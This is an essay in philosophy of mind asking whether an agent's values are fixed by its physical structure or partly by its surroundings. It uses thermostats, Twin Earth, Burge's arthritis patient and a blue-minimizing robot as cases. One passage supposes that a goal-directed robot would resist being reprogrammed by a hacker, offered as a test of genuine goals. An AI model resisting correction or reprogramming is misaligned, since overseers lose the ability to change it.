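# Are an Agent's Values Its Physical Structure? What the Agent and What the Environment Contribute

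## What the question asks

An agent, in the broad sense common in philosophy and decision theory, is anything that acts on its surroundings to bring about some outcomes rather than others. People and rats are agents, and so are some machines on generous definitions. An agent's values are the outcomes it pursues. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether facts about an agent's values are facts about its physical structure alone or also about its environment. Physical structure here means the arrangement and state of the agent's parts at a given time. The environment is everything outside the agent that affects it or that it affects, in the past or now.

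Two everyday comparisons suggest opposite answers. Ana and Ruth are in the same kitchen on the same evening, with the same kettle and corkscrew within reach. Ana makes tea and Ruth opens a bottle of wine, so the difference seems to come from the women. Then Ana, who was singing in the kitchen, goes to a library and keeps silent. Since she is the same person in both places, the rooms seem to explain the change.

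Neither comparison settles where the values are. Something that stays the same on both sides of a comparison cannot explain the difference between them, however much it contributes to the behaviour. For example, McCarthy (1979) observed in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that a computer program's structure determines what it will do in any given environment. But working out its behaviour by simulation requires simulating the environment as well as the program.

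There are other gaps. Ana may sing in the kitchen and stay silent in the library while having the same values in both rooms, including a wish not to bother people. What she sees and hears in the library also changes the state of her brain, so her physical structure is not strictly the same in the two rooms. And Ana and Ruth may differ inside because they grew up in different households, in which case their environments thirty years ago caused the difference between them in the kitchen.

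### A thin and a demanding sense of "value"

In the thin sense, an agent values whatever its behaviour steers towards across varied circumstances. A thermostat, in this sense, values a certain room temperature. *Descriptive vs. specifiable values* (tsvibt, 2022), an essay on artificial agents, comes close to this definition when it replaces "values" with "what directions a mind ends up pushing the world in".

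The words "across varied circumstances" exclude outcomes that an agent tends to produce but does not steer towards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) records the objection that if a desire were simply any disposition to bring something about, a woman who tends to stutter would desire to stutter. But if something made it harder for her to stutter, she would not look for another way to do it.

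In the demanding sense, an agent that values something wants it and also endorses wanting it. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, complained that philosophers routinely treat wanting and valuing as the same thing. His example is a squash player who, losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player places no value on the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson thought that lasting desires could be like this too. He describes a man who believes his sexual inclinations are the devil's work and so, unlike an ordinary celibate, sees no loss in giving up sex.

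An addict who hates a drug but keeps finding ways to get it therefore values it in the thin sense but not in the demanding one. In *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, Jahn and Beck (2023) describe two well-known accounts of endorsement. David Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it, and Michael Smith held that it is to believe one has a reason to want or do it. A thermostat values nothing on either account. In *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) doubts that desiring and valuing differ in kind. He sees them as largely overlapping patterns, with valuing more long-term and more closely tied to what a person would affirm on reflection.

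### Ends and means

Ana wants an umbrella only on wet days. She wants it as a means to staying dry, which she wants for its own sake, or at least more nearly so. Watson describes the standard model from decision theory, in which an agent assigns a number to each outcome and combines those numbers with probabilities to rank the available actions. Suppose Ana values staying dry at 10, getting wet at 0 and the nuisance of carrying an umbrella at −2, and suppose the umbrella always works. If she takes it, she gets 10 − 2 = 8. If she leaves it at home and the chance of rain is *p*, her expected value is 10(1 − *p*). Taking the umbrella is better when 8 is greater than 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 0.2. At a 10 per cent chance of rain she leaves it (9 against 8), and at 60 per cent she takes it (8 against 4). Her preference about the umbrella changes with the chance of rain, even though she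 still values the outcomes at 10, 0 and −2.

What an agent wants as a means changes throughout the day. Someone who wants one thing and comes to believe that a second would help them get it will normally come to want the second too, and want it more the more useful it looks. Surroundings change beliefs, so they also change what agents want as means, but it does not follow that they change what agents want as ends.

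Surroundings may still be able to change an agent's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ben, who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win, and wants this for its own sake. No infant has that desire, so Ben must have acquired it later. To show that a change of surroundings has changed an end, an experimenter would need to rule out the possibility that the agent's behaviour changed only because its beliefs did, for instance by keeping its beliefs about what leads to what the same throughout.

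Wanting something for its own sake is also different from wanting it for its internal properties alone. According to Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* (1999), Christine Korsgaard and others hold that a thing can have value as an end without having that value purely because of its internal properties. For example, someone may treasure a ring for its own sake because it belonged to their grandmother.

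### Identity, fixing and carrying

"Values are physical structure" can mean several things. The strongest reading is an identity claim, on which a value is a physical structure in the way that water is H2O. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, everything that is water is H2O and everything that is H2O is water. An identity claim also asserts more than a perfect correlation. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, pointed out that if light merely accompanied electromagnetic radiation, one could still ask what makes it do so, but if light is the radiation, there is nothing left to ask. Philosophers have made identity claims about desire. Carolyn Morillo, for example, identified desires with episodes of pleasure, and episodes of pleasure with the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system. Critics of the identity claim sometimes object that it is empty, which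 is different from objecting that it is false.

A weaker claim is that structure fixes values, meaning that no two agents could differ in their values without differing in their structure. Philosophers call this supervenience. Structure could fix values in this sense without values fixing structure or being identical to it. For example, pupils' marks fix their class average, but classes with different marks can have the same average, and an average is not a list of marks. Putnam's later position was somewhat similar. According to a review of his *Representation and Reality* (1991), he despaired of reducing mental states to anything else, yet allowed that individual mental states may supervene on computational ones.

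A still weaker claim is that structure carries values, meaning that whenever an agent has a value, some physical mechanism in the agent underlies it. Chess players who have lost a queen may use a salt cellar in its place. The salt cellar carries the role of the queen, but the game makes it a queen, not anything in the glass or the salt. Schwitzgebel's account of desire gives structure this carrying role. He argues that to desire something is to be disposed to act, feel and think in a characteristic pattern, and that the architecture of the brain matters only because it supports the pattern. Aliens with a radically different architecture would have the desire if they fitted the pattern closely enough.

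The main argument against the identity claim starts from multiple realization, the idea that physically different mechanisms can implement the same mental state. Putnam's example is hunger in a mammal and in an octopus. If hunger is a physical-chemical state of the brain, both animals must be in that state when they are hungry, and only hungry creatures can be in it. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that at least one psychological state, such as hunger, would have different physical correlates in the two animals. One such case would refute his opponents, who held that every psychological state is a brain state.

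This was a prediction about what neuroscience would find, and Putnam himself mentioned evidence against it. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with nearly identical structures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, the philosopher John Bickle has stressed that neuroscientists routinely assume that mechanisms are continuous across species.

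Lewis had a different reply, which accepts Putnam's point about the octopus. There is only one winning lottery number, but it can be 03 this week and have been 61 last week. Hunger could likewise be one physical state in mammals and another in molluscs. Temperature is a precedent from physics, since it is mean molecular kinetic energy in a gas and something else in a solid or a plasma. The reply seems sound but incomplete. Injury and development can shift a function from one neural structure to another within a single brain, so the identities may have to become very narrow, perhaps as narrow as hunger in one animal at one stage of its life. A list of such identities would also not explain what a hungry dog and a hungry octopus have in common.

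Even if Putnam's argument succeeds and different structures can have the same value, structure may still fix values, just as a list of marks fixes its average even though other lists have the same average. A counterexample would need two agents with the same structure but different values, which is why philosophers imagine physical duplicates living in different surroundings.

### Three roles for the environment

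An agent's past environment helped make it what it is now. Ben, for example, likes the Blue Jackets partly because of his past environment.

The environment can also activate a desire the agent already has. Nora, another character in the encyclopedia's discussion of desire, has a standing wish to try new teas, which is usually inactive. It becomes active when she notices an unfamiliar tin on her boyfriend's kitchen counter. Passing conditions can also make a desire more or less effective without altering it. A person's readiness to help a child may vary with mood and sleepiness, but it would be odd to conclude that the strength of the person's desire for the child to do well varies too.

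The last possibility is that the surroundings play a constituting role, meaning that they are part of what it is to have the value. Some states plainly involve the surroundings in this way. Putnam remarked in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* that being a thousand miles from Paris is, in one sense of the word, a state of a person. Nobody could detect that state by examining the person alone. Tyler Burge argued in *Other Bodies* that mental states can also depend on the nature of a person's physical environment, or on how other people specify what that environment is like.

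Much of the disagreement about whether values are "in the brain" seems to come from confusing these roles. One person says that Ben's upbringing gave him his love of hockey, and infers that it cannot be just a fact about his brain. Another says that a brain injury could remove it, and infers that it must be. Both observations can be true, but neither bears on what his love of hockey consists of. The open question is whether values are more like scratches on a table, which are scratches whoever made them, or more like banknotes, which are genuine only if the right institution printed them, so that even a perfect forgery is still a forgery.

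Ruth Millikan and David Papineau hold that a desire is a state with the biological function of producing certain actions. On the usual account of biological functions, a state's function depends on what natural selection favoured in earlier generations. If Millikan and Papineau are right, the past helps constitute an agent's desires as well as shaping them, and a complete description of the agent's present structure would leave out part of what makes them the desires they are.

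### Direction of fit, and four answers

Since Elizabeth Anscombe, philosophers have said that beliefs and desires differ in direction of fit. A belief should match the world. If Ana believes there is tea in the tin and the tin is empty, her belief is wrong. A desire makes the world match it. If she wants there to be tea in the tin, she fills it. It is difficult to say what direction of fit means without the metaphor. Some philosophers read it as a claim about what ought to conform to what, and others as a claim about what tends to cause what. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, count the idea that the world should conform to desires among the dogmas of the field. The causal reading is closer to values in the thin sense, since steering means bringing the world into line with something.

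An account of values therefore has to explain what connects the agent to the particular outcome it steers towards. There are four possible answers. The identity answer is that a value is a physical structure in the agent, such as a state of the brain's reward system. The functional-role answer, which Lewis and the early Putnam defended for mental states in general, is that a value is whatever inner state has the right causes and effects among the agent's perceptions, beliefs and actions, regardless of what it is made of. The relational answer, which extends Burge's argument to values, is that a value consists partly in the agent's relation to its surroundings or its history. The interpretationist answer, associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, is that an agent has the values that the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it, whether or not any single inner state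 corresponds to them.

These answers can conflict when applied to ordinary people. Jahn and Beck describe Barak, who cared for his partner Abby for years and then fell into a severe depression. He no longer tries to settle their quarrels, responds little to her good or bad news and gives her needs no special weight, yet he sincerely says that he values the relationship. He may still value it if valuing is an inner state that normally produces caring conduct, but not if valuing is the pattern of conduct, feeling and thought itself. Jahn and Beck do not choose between these accounts. They suspect that the choice depends partly on what the concept is for, since a psychologist looking for the mechanism behind Barak's behaviour and a friend wondering how he will treat Abby next week may need the word for different purposes.

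## What a thermostat's parts settle and what its surroundings settle

A thermostat has so few parts that one can work out what each contributes. The usual sensor is a bimetallic strip, made of two metals that expand at different rates. According to *Thermostats*, a page from a construction training manual, the metals are brass and invar, an alloy of nickel and iron. Brass expands more when heated, so the strip bends towards the invar side as the room warms and bends back as it cools. One end of the strip is fixed, and the other carries an electrical contact. A dial moves a second contact nearer or further away. When the room is cool enough, the contacts meet and current flows to whatever machine is at the other end of the wire. The dial therefore controls the temperature at which the contacts meet, which is the set point.

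Nothing in the strip or the dial determines what the machine is. Suppose the set point is 20°C, so that the switch is closed whenever the room is below 20 and open otherwise. Each minute the room closes 10 per cent of the gap between its own temperature and the temperature outside, and the machine adds or removes 2°C if it is running. If the room is at *T* and the outside air is at *O*, then a minute later the room is at

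*T* + 0.1(*O* − *T*) + *m*

where *m* is 2 for a running heater, −2 for a running air conditioner and 0 for a machine that is off.

In the first case, the switch controls a heater and it is 5°C outside. At exactly 20°C the heater is off, so the room loses a tenth of the 15-degree difference from outside and drops to 18.5. The switch then closes. In the next minute the room loses 1.35 degrees and gains 2, which brings it to 19.15, and two more minutes bring it to 20.26, where the heater stops. The temperature keeps cycling like this, always between 18.5 and 20.5. If someone opens a window, the temperature returns to that range once the window is shut. So the switch, with this heater in this room, steers the temperature towards roughly 20°C.

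If the same switch is connected to an air conditioner on a 30°C day and the room starts at 19°C, the switch closes and the air conditioner runs. The room gains 1.1 degrees from outside and loses 2 to the air conditioner, so it drops to 18.1°C and then to 17.29°C. The switch stays closed because the room is still below 20°C, and the temperature sinks towards 10°C, where the air conditioner removes heat as fast as it leaks in. If the room starts at 21°C, the air conditioner never runs and the room warms to 30°C. The change in weather did not reverse the result, since the air conditioner would also make the room sink towards −15°C on the 5°C day.

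Manufacturers also sell the opposite kind of switch. AutomationDirect's *Dual Adjustable Thermostats* combine two thermostats in one housing. When the air rises above the set point, the one with a red dial, which is for heaters, opens its contacts, and the one with a blue dial closes them. Two switches and two machines make four pairings, and the same arithmetic gives the result for each.

| Switch | Heater, 5°C outside | Air conditioner, 30°C outside |
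|---|---|---|
| Closes below 20°C | Stays between 18.5 and 20.5 | Goes to 10 or 30, depending on the start |
| Closes above 20°C | Goes to 5 or 25, depending on the start | Stays between 19 and 21 |

Replacing either the switch or the machine with its opposite ruins the regulation, but replacing both restores it. A switch therefore keeps a room near 20°C only in combination with the right machine.

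A different comparison uses two rooms with the same heaters and an outside temperature of 5°C, but the switch in the first has a set point of 18°C and the switch in the second has a set point of 22°C. The first room stays between 16.7 and 18.7°C, and the second between 20.3 and 22.3°C. Only the switches differ, so they explain why the second room is warmer. The heaters matter as much as they did before, since both rooms would cool to 5°C without them, but they cannot explain the difference because they are the same in both rooms.

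Some differences between devices have no effect in a given room. When it is 5°C outside, this heater can raise the room to 25°C at most. Switches with set points of 26°C and 30°C would both keep it running constantly, so the two rooms would end up equally warm. At 15°C outside, one room would settle near 26°C and the other near 30°C. An observer who saw the devices only in winter would have no reason to think they differed.

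Counting the heater as part of the agent reduces what the surroundings contribute but does not remove it. This boundary seems reasonable, and it makes a switch with a heater and a switch with an air conditioner different agents with different structures, so the first comparison no longer shows one structure steering in two ways. But suppose the heater is in one room and its switch in another. The switch's room sinks to 5°C, the switch stays closed, and the heater brings the other room to 25°C and keeps it there. The switch and heater have the same parts and wiring as before, but they regulate neither room's temperature because the heat does not reach the strip.

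### Three beliefs and one goal

McCarthy considered a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He ascribed three beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He did not ascribe to it any beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs.

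McCarthy had separate tests for whether ascribing beliefs or wants to a machine is legitimate and whether it is useful. It is legitimate when the ascription gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or repair or improve it. McCarthy thought ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but not very useful, since anyone can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. Jonathan Bennett, by contrast, thought thermostats were too simple to be described as wanting anything.

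Ascribing beliefs is more useful for thermostats as a class, because they measure temperature in many ways, and McCarthy pointed out that the three beliefs vary less from one model to another than the mechanisms do. Ascribing beliefs also helps with repairs. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, McCarthy asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had tried to turn off the flow of hot water, but a valve was stuck.

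He also considered a thermostat whose wires to the furnace someone has cut. It can no longer affect the room, yet McCarthy still wanted to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, partly because saying so might help a person fix it. His justification was that we may distinguish a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts. That seems right, but it relies on more than the parts. A strip and a pair of contacts that close in the cold could equally be a broken heating control or an unfinished frost alarm. To tell which, one would need to know where the wires used to go or what someone meant to do with them. (Fred Dretske also used the thermostat, to separate what triggers a behaviour from what wired the trigger to it.)

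McCarthy's formal definition of belief includes the machine's surroundings. He proposed criteria for judging whether a whole set of belief ascriptions, *B*, is a good or bad account of machine *M* in world *W*, because he doubted that any general formula could derive a machine's beliefs from its state. Beliefs should come from observation or follow from earlier beliefs, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. Simpler sets are better, so we ascribe no beliefs to a stone that never changes or does anything.

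By these criteria, the three beliefs and the goal fit the device well in the heated room. They fit poorly in the air-conditioned room, where the device responds to the belief that the room is too cold by making it colder. *M* is the same in both rooms, and only *W* differs. Adding a false belief that the connected machine is a heater would make the ascription fit again, but nothing else the device does gives reason to ascribe that belief, and McCarthy preferred economical ascriptions.

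### Taking the labels off

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, thought that a thermostat could not even believe the room is too cold, because it has no concept of heat. He therefore replaced terms like "room" and "cold" with letters. The thermostat can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F, it should do K. With other inputs and outputs, the same mechanism could control the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train. The air conditioner changed which temperatures the room would reach, but Dennett's changes can remove the connection to temperature altogether.

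He then made the device more elaborate a step at a time. First he gave it new ways of finding out about temperature. It got an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. Next he gave it more to do. It chooses the fuel for the boiler, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping.

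Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job. The original switch could control a water tank without modification, but a device that looks for shivering people and buys boiler fuel could not. In Dennett's terms, the inner states now have more connections to each other and to the world, and fewer assignments of meaning to F, G and K make sense of them all. Eventually only one assignment is left in practice, although he added that there is never only one in principle. At that point he was prepared to say the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room, both because of where it is and what it does there and because we cannot imagine anywhere else it would work.

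In the worked example, the thermostat's switch closes below 20°C. Its designer could add a rule that reverses the connection if the room moves further from 20 for three minutes in a row, so that the switch closes above 20 instead. With the heater, the rule never applies, because the room never moves away from 20 for more than two minutes in a row. With the air conditioner, a room that starts at 19 drops to 18.1, 17.29 and 16.56. The connection then reverses, the air conditioner stops, and the room warms up and then stays between 19 and 21. The device now holds the room near 20 with either machine, so making its structure more complicated has made the outcome depend less on which machine it is connected to.

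Dennett described a complex device and its environment as constraining each other. A device fixed in a particular state needs a very particular environment to work in. If its state is free to vary and the environment changes, its senses register the change and its state adjusts to suit. This gives some support to the view that values are located in structure. For an animal or a person, a full description of the inside might rule out nearly every environment but the right one, and someone who knew only the structure could then say with some confidence what the agent was after.

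The environment would still have a role, however. Dennett argued that the simple thermostat's belief is about one particular boiler because the thermostat is fastened to that boiler. He thought the same of people. Someone who believes the boiler is on has a belief about the boiler in their own cellar, and no amount of detail about their brain would distinguish it from an identical boiler elsewhere. (Putnam's Twin Earth is the well-known case of this kind.) Dennett saw no "magic moment" between the thermostat and the person, only a very large difference of degree. The thermostat may therefore be a misleading guide to how much the surroundings contribute for people, even if they contribute in the same way.

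### The blue-minimizing robot

A device can also be complicated enough to look purposeful and yet fail as soon as its surroundings become unusual. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander (2011) imagined a robot that moves forward, sweeps a camera around, and fires a laser at anything whose blue component passes a threshold. People watching it would say that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

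Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. On every visit, the robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram. Next someone fits a colour-inverting lens over its camera, and the robot does nothing to prevent this. Afterwards it shoots at yellow things, because they now register as blue.

He concludes that the robot never had the goal of minimizing blue and is not minimizing or maximizing anything. It carries out its program, and the goal belonged to the people who built it. He also rejects the suggestion that the robot had a more complicated goal, such as minimizing whatever registers as blue except for holograms, because that would be choosing a goal after the fact to fit the robot's behavior.

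Alexander also supposes that the robot has a side module with human-level intelligence that understands exactly how holograms work, yet the robot still shoots the hologram. This adds less to the argument than it seems to because, as several readers noted in the comments, the module can only watch and has no control over the laser. Similarly, if a surgeon gave someone else control of a man's arm, we could not infer what the arm was for from the man's understanding of what it was doing.

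The fullest reply came from a commenter called Richard, who argued that showing how a goal works does not explain it away. He described a goal as a variable that a control system keeps near some reference value. For the robot, the variable is the number of blue objects and the reference value is zero. The laser reduces the number by firing when there are too many. A blue object that the laser cannot destroy is a disturbance the robot cannot overcome, like a frost too hard for a heater to keep a room warm. Alexander objected that the program contains no such variable, only an instruction to fire on seeing blue. Richard answered that the robot is a control system because of its environment, in which shooting blue objects destroys them.

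He illustrated this with a thermostat. On a workbench it responds to a stimulus, and an experimenter can warm or cool the sensor at will and watch the switch open and close. In a house the experimenter loses that freedom, because the thermostat affects the temperature it senses. If someone puts a candle near the sensor, the sensor stays at the same temperature and the rest of the room gets colder. In the worked example, a candle that kept the strip 3 degrees warmer than the room would leave the room between 15.8 and 17.8°C, the same range that a set point of 17°C would produce without a candle. A person who measured only the room could not tell whether the surroundings or the dial had changed.

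Alexander's test for a goal was stability. A robot that wanted to kill terrorists would try to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because reprogramming it would leave more terrorists alive. The blue-minimizing robot would not resist the hacker. Alexander used the same reasoning to argue that the robot doesn't want to see less blue either, since it would then shoot its own camera once and do nothing more.

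The stability test seems too strict for values in the thin sense. A mouse does not resist an operation that will change its appetite, because it doesn't know such operations exist, and nobody concludes that it doesn't want food. The test measures foresight and self-knowledge as well as steering. The hologram is better evidence, because nobody has tampered with the robot. The robot fires, the blue remains, and the robot never tries anything else. In this respect it resembles the woman who tends to stutter but does not steer towards stuttering. Another commenter made a similar, more general point that when behaviour has a goal, the means vary with circumstances while the end stays much the same.

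By that standard the robot has a little of what a goal requires. It finds blue objects wherever they are in its path, and it copes with changes in their number and shape. Calling it a destroyer of blue objects predicts what it will do among new objects, provided that its laser works and its lens is clear. By contrast, Dennett notes that we could say a lectern wants to stay where it is, but this would predict nothing we did not already know. Researchers have since proposed Bayesian tests of whether "agent" or "device" describes a system better.

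Even describing the robot's target as "blue" depends on where the robot has been. One commenter pointed out that white, fuchsia and teal objects all have a high blue component, so the program as Alexander describes it would fire at those too. People would have called the robot a blue-minimizer only in a place without such objects.

In his exchange with Richard, Alexander agreed that the robot has goals on Richard's definition, and said he would instead claim that those goals "are not context-independent and reflective". This weaker claim looks correct, and it also fits the thermostat. What the robot destroys depends on the lens as much as on the program, just as the temperature of the room depends on the machine as much as on the switch.

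Giving the robot an explicit goal does not fully solve the problem either. Wei Dai's variant of the robot behaves the same way but does plan. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will turn another colour, and prefers fewer blue cells. The preference is now stored inside the robot, but the real world is not a flat grid of coloured cells, so it remains unclear which real outcome the robot wants.

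### The ant on the beach

In the cases so far, changing the surroundings changed where things ended up. Surroundings can also change the route to the same end. Herbert Simon (1981), in *The Psychology of Thinking*, describes an ant walking home across a beach. It angles across a steep slope, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Simon draws its path on paper and imagines that a friend might take it for the track of a skier, or of a boat sailing upwind among shoals. He attributes the path's complexity to the beach. Another small creature heading for the same place might well leave a similar track.

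Simon offered this as a testable hypothesis. One could build a machine the size of an ant, with similar senses, and give it a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round obstacles it cannot cross. If it moves like an ant on this beach and on similar ones, the rules are enough to explain how ants move there, however complex a real ant may be at the level of cells. He then replaced "ant" with "man" and proposed that human behaviour, too, looks complicated mainly because human surroundings are complicated.

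The beach explains why the ant's path bends, but not why it leads home. On a smoother beach the same ant would take a straighter path to the same nest, and an ant from another nest would cross the same beach to somewhere else. Simon says that the ant has a general sense of where home lies, and that its path shows an underlying direction. So the story is much better evidence that the ant's means come from its environment than that its ends do, though people sometimes use it to argue that behaviour comes from the environment.

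Simon's claim that people are fairly simple also depends on what he counts as part of a person. He preferred to count a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. The remaining organism is fairly simple, but only because he has counted most of what distinguishes one adult from another as environment. If the environment is everything outside the agent, memories are part of the agent's physical structure. The ant's sense of where home lies is then part of the ant, whether it was born with that sense or acquired it on the way out.

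### Many governors

Modeling a person takes more than one set point. *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series of essays by the pseudonymous bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold, proposes that a mind consists of many control systems, called governors. Each has a sensor, a set point and an error signal, which is the difference between the sensor's reading and the set point. The thirst governor tracks the concentration of the blood plasma, which has a set point in humans of about 280 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram. Thirst is the error signal, and drinking brings it back to zero. Body temperature has two governors, one against heat and one against cold. The larger a governor's error, the more influence it has on what the person does next.

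People can then differ in their set points, as the switches set to 18 and 22 do. Slime Mold Time Mold suspect that this accounts for only a small part of personality, because the set points we know about, such as the one for body temperature, are much the same in everyone, with the exception of body weight. They put more emphasis on how strongly each governor votes and how much error it tolerates before acting. Two people with the same set point for danger could behave very differently if fear had twice as many votes in one as in the other.

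A governor acts on what its sensor reads. Slime Mold Time Mold describe an old thermostat with a metal coil for a sensor. If someone ties a string round the coil so that it always reads 60°F (about 16°C), and the set point is 72°F (about 22°C), the heating will run until the string comes off or the thermostat breaks, however hot the house becomes. In normal use the coil follows the temperature of the house, so steering towards a reading has the same effect as steering towards a temperature.

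They claim that the brain does not represent value at all. A glass of water is worth a lot in the desert and very little on the shores of Lake Champlain. Wearing a heavy coat is a good idea in Saskatchewan in January and a bad one in an Arizona summer. They conclude that actions have specific effects, such as warming the body, but no value in themselves.

To show what goes wrong without governors, they imagine a mouse in a cage with a red lever that raises the temperature and a blue lever that lowers it. The mouse learns only from reward and punishment. When it is too hot, it presses red, gets hotter and gives the red lever a value of −1. It then presses blue, gets cooler and gives the blue lever +1. It keeps pressing blue until the cage is too cold, then the value of blue gradually drops to 0 and the mouse stops. Red is still at −1, because pressing it has only ever made things worse, so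 the mouse stays cold even though the red lever would warm it. A mouse with governors would have learned that red warms and blue cools, and could use either fact when it needed to.

The coat and the levers, however, are means. A coat's value, like that of Ana's umbrella, depends on the weather, even while the wearer's end, staying at a comfortable temperature, remains the same. The argument counts against storing one fixed number for each object or action, but not against values in the thin sense. The set points that Slime Mold Time Mold propose would be good examples of such values.

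The mouse example is also weak. In Q-learning, the algorithm that Slime Mold Time Mold present, the learner keeps a separate value for each action in each state, so pressing blue could be worth +1 in a hot cage and −1 in a cold one. They reply that the mouse would then need thousands of separate values and could not generalize from one situation to another. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Re SMTM*, a critique of the series, answers that a brain can assign value to expected consequences as well as to actions. A cold mouse that expects the red lever to bring relief, and values relief, has a reason to press it. Byrnes responds similarly to their remark that the first doughnut after work is rewarding and the tenth is not. Eating a doughnut when hungry is different from eating one when full, and a value signal in the brain can differ between the two.

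Byrnes agrees that the brain uses feedback but thinks that a set point and an error signal are too narrow a model of it. His example is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that help control hunger. A hormone from the empty stomach excites them, and hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. Their output affects pain tolerance and heat production as well as the motivation to eat. This is feedback, but it is hard to find a single stored target in it. He points readers to the literature on "settling points", which are levels at which opposing influences balance without anything in the system representing that level.

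A heated room can hold a steady temperature with or without a set point. If it is 5°C outside and the heater is jammed on, the room settles at 25°C, where it gains and loses 2 degrees a minute, though no part of the heater or the room is set to 25. When the weather warms to 10°C, that room settles at 30, while a room with a thermostat set to 20 stays between 19 and 21. On a single day of steady weather, both rooms would seem to be regulated. If a person's weight is more like the temperature of the room with the jammed heater, its stability is no evidence of a target in the brain, and a change in the food supply could move it without altering any set point.

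## Physical duplicates in different surroundings

The same switch kept a heated room near 20°C but let an air-conditioned room cool towards 10°C. That case was easy because the switch could be wired to either a heater or an air conditioner. For people, philosophers imagine physical duplicates, agents with exactly the same structure but different surroundings or histories, and ask whether their values differ.

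Nobody can observe such duplicates, so philosophers can only judge how to describe them, and their judgements differ. The duplicates respond in the same way to the same stimuli because they have the same structure, so any difference in what they want must be a difference in something other than how they respond.

### Thirst on Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like Earth. People there speak English, but the liquid they call "water" is a different compound, which he abbreviated as XYZ. It fills their lakes, and it tastes and quenches thirst like water. Oscar lives on Earth in 1750. His double on Twin Earth has the same feelings, thoughts and interior monologue, and chemists on neither planet can yet tell the two liquids apart.

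Putnam held that in 1750 Oscar's word "water" nevertheless referred to H2O and his double's referred to XYZ. We can teach the word by pointing to a sample, and it then applies to whatever is the same liquid as most of what people around us have called "water". Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question. If Oscar had called a glass of XYZ "water", he would have been wrong, although chemists could not have discovered the mistake for about another fifty years.

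Oscar's double cannot be an exact duplicate, because a human body is mostly water. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and said that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. He then imagined a molecule-for-molecule copy of himself on a Twin Earth where the words "elm" and "beech" are swapped, so that the copy means beech when he says "elm".

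Putnam was writing about words, but his example also applies to desires. Suppose he and his copy each order "an elm" for the garden. Putnam's gardener delivers an elm, his copy's gardener delivers a beech, and both get what they ordered. It seems natural to say they wanted different trees.

Thirst is a less clear case. If Oscar wants water, and water is H2O, then he and his double want different things. But if someone moved Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep, he would drink a glass of XYZ at breakfast, stop being thirsty and want nothing more. If he later learned what he had drunk, he would probably not feel that he had missed anything. If the range of circumstances that matters for the thin sense of "value" includes both planets, Oscar and his double both value a drink that relieves thirst. Oscar wants H2O only as a means, just as Ana wants her umbrella only as a means.

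A better case is a person who treasures a ring for its own sake because it was her grandmother's. Her duplicate on Twin Earth treasures a different ring, which belonged to a different woman. If a thief swapped the rings, neither owner would notice, but both would be upset if they found out. XYZ would satisfy a thirsty person as well as water does, but neither owner would accept the other's ring as a substitute for her own. If surroundings help to determine what people want as ends, desires for particular people and things are the clearest examples.

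### The patient with arthritis

Twin Earth differs from Earth physically, whereas Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, changes only how other people use a word. Burge imagines a patient who has had arthritis for years and has many ordinary beliefs about it, such as that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles. He also fears it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

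Burge then imagined the same man with the same physical history, from birth to the moment he tells the doctor his fear. He has the same pains, hears the same sounds and says the same words. But in his community, doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge argued that this man has no beliefs about arthritis, since nobody around him uses a word for just that disease and he could hardly have picked up the notion by himself. His beliefs and fears are therefore different, although everything in his body is the same.

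One of the patient's value judgments is that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. In the other community, he judges that it is better to have any of a broader class of ailments than cancer of the liver, and if he wishes to be free of "arthritis", he wishes to be free of that broader class. Frances Egan's *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* describes Burge's conclusion as applying to desires as well as beliefs.

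Michael McKinsey has questioned whether the example shows that the contents of beliefs depend on surroundings. One might say, for example, that the patient has his own notion of arthritis in both communities, on which it can occur in thighs. The patient's reaction to the doctor counts against this, because he gives up the belief instead of saying that he was using the word in his own way. But his reaction also points to something that is the same in both communities, his willingness to let doctors decide what the word covers.

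The difference may not matter much for many desires. In both communities, the patient wants the pain in his thigh to stop, whatever the doctors call it.

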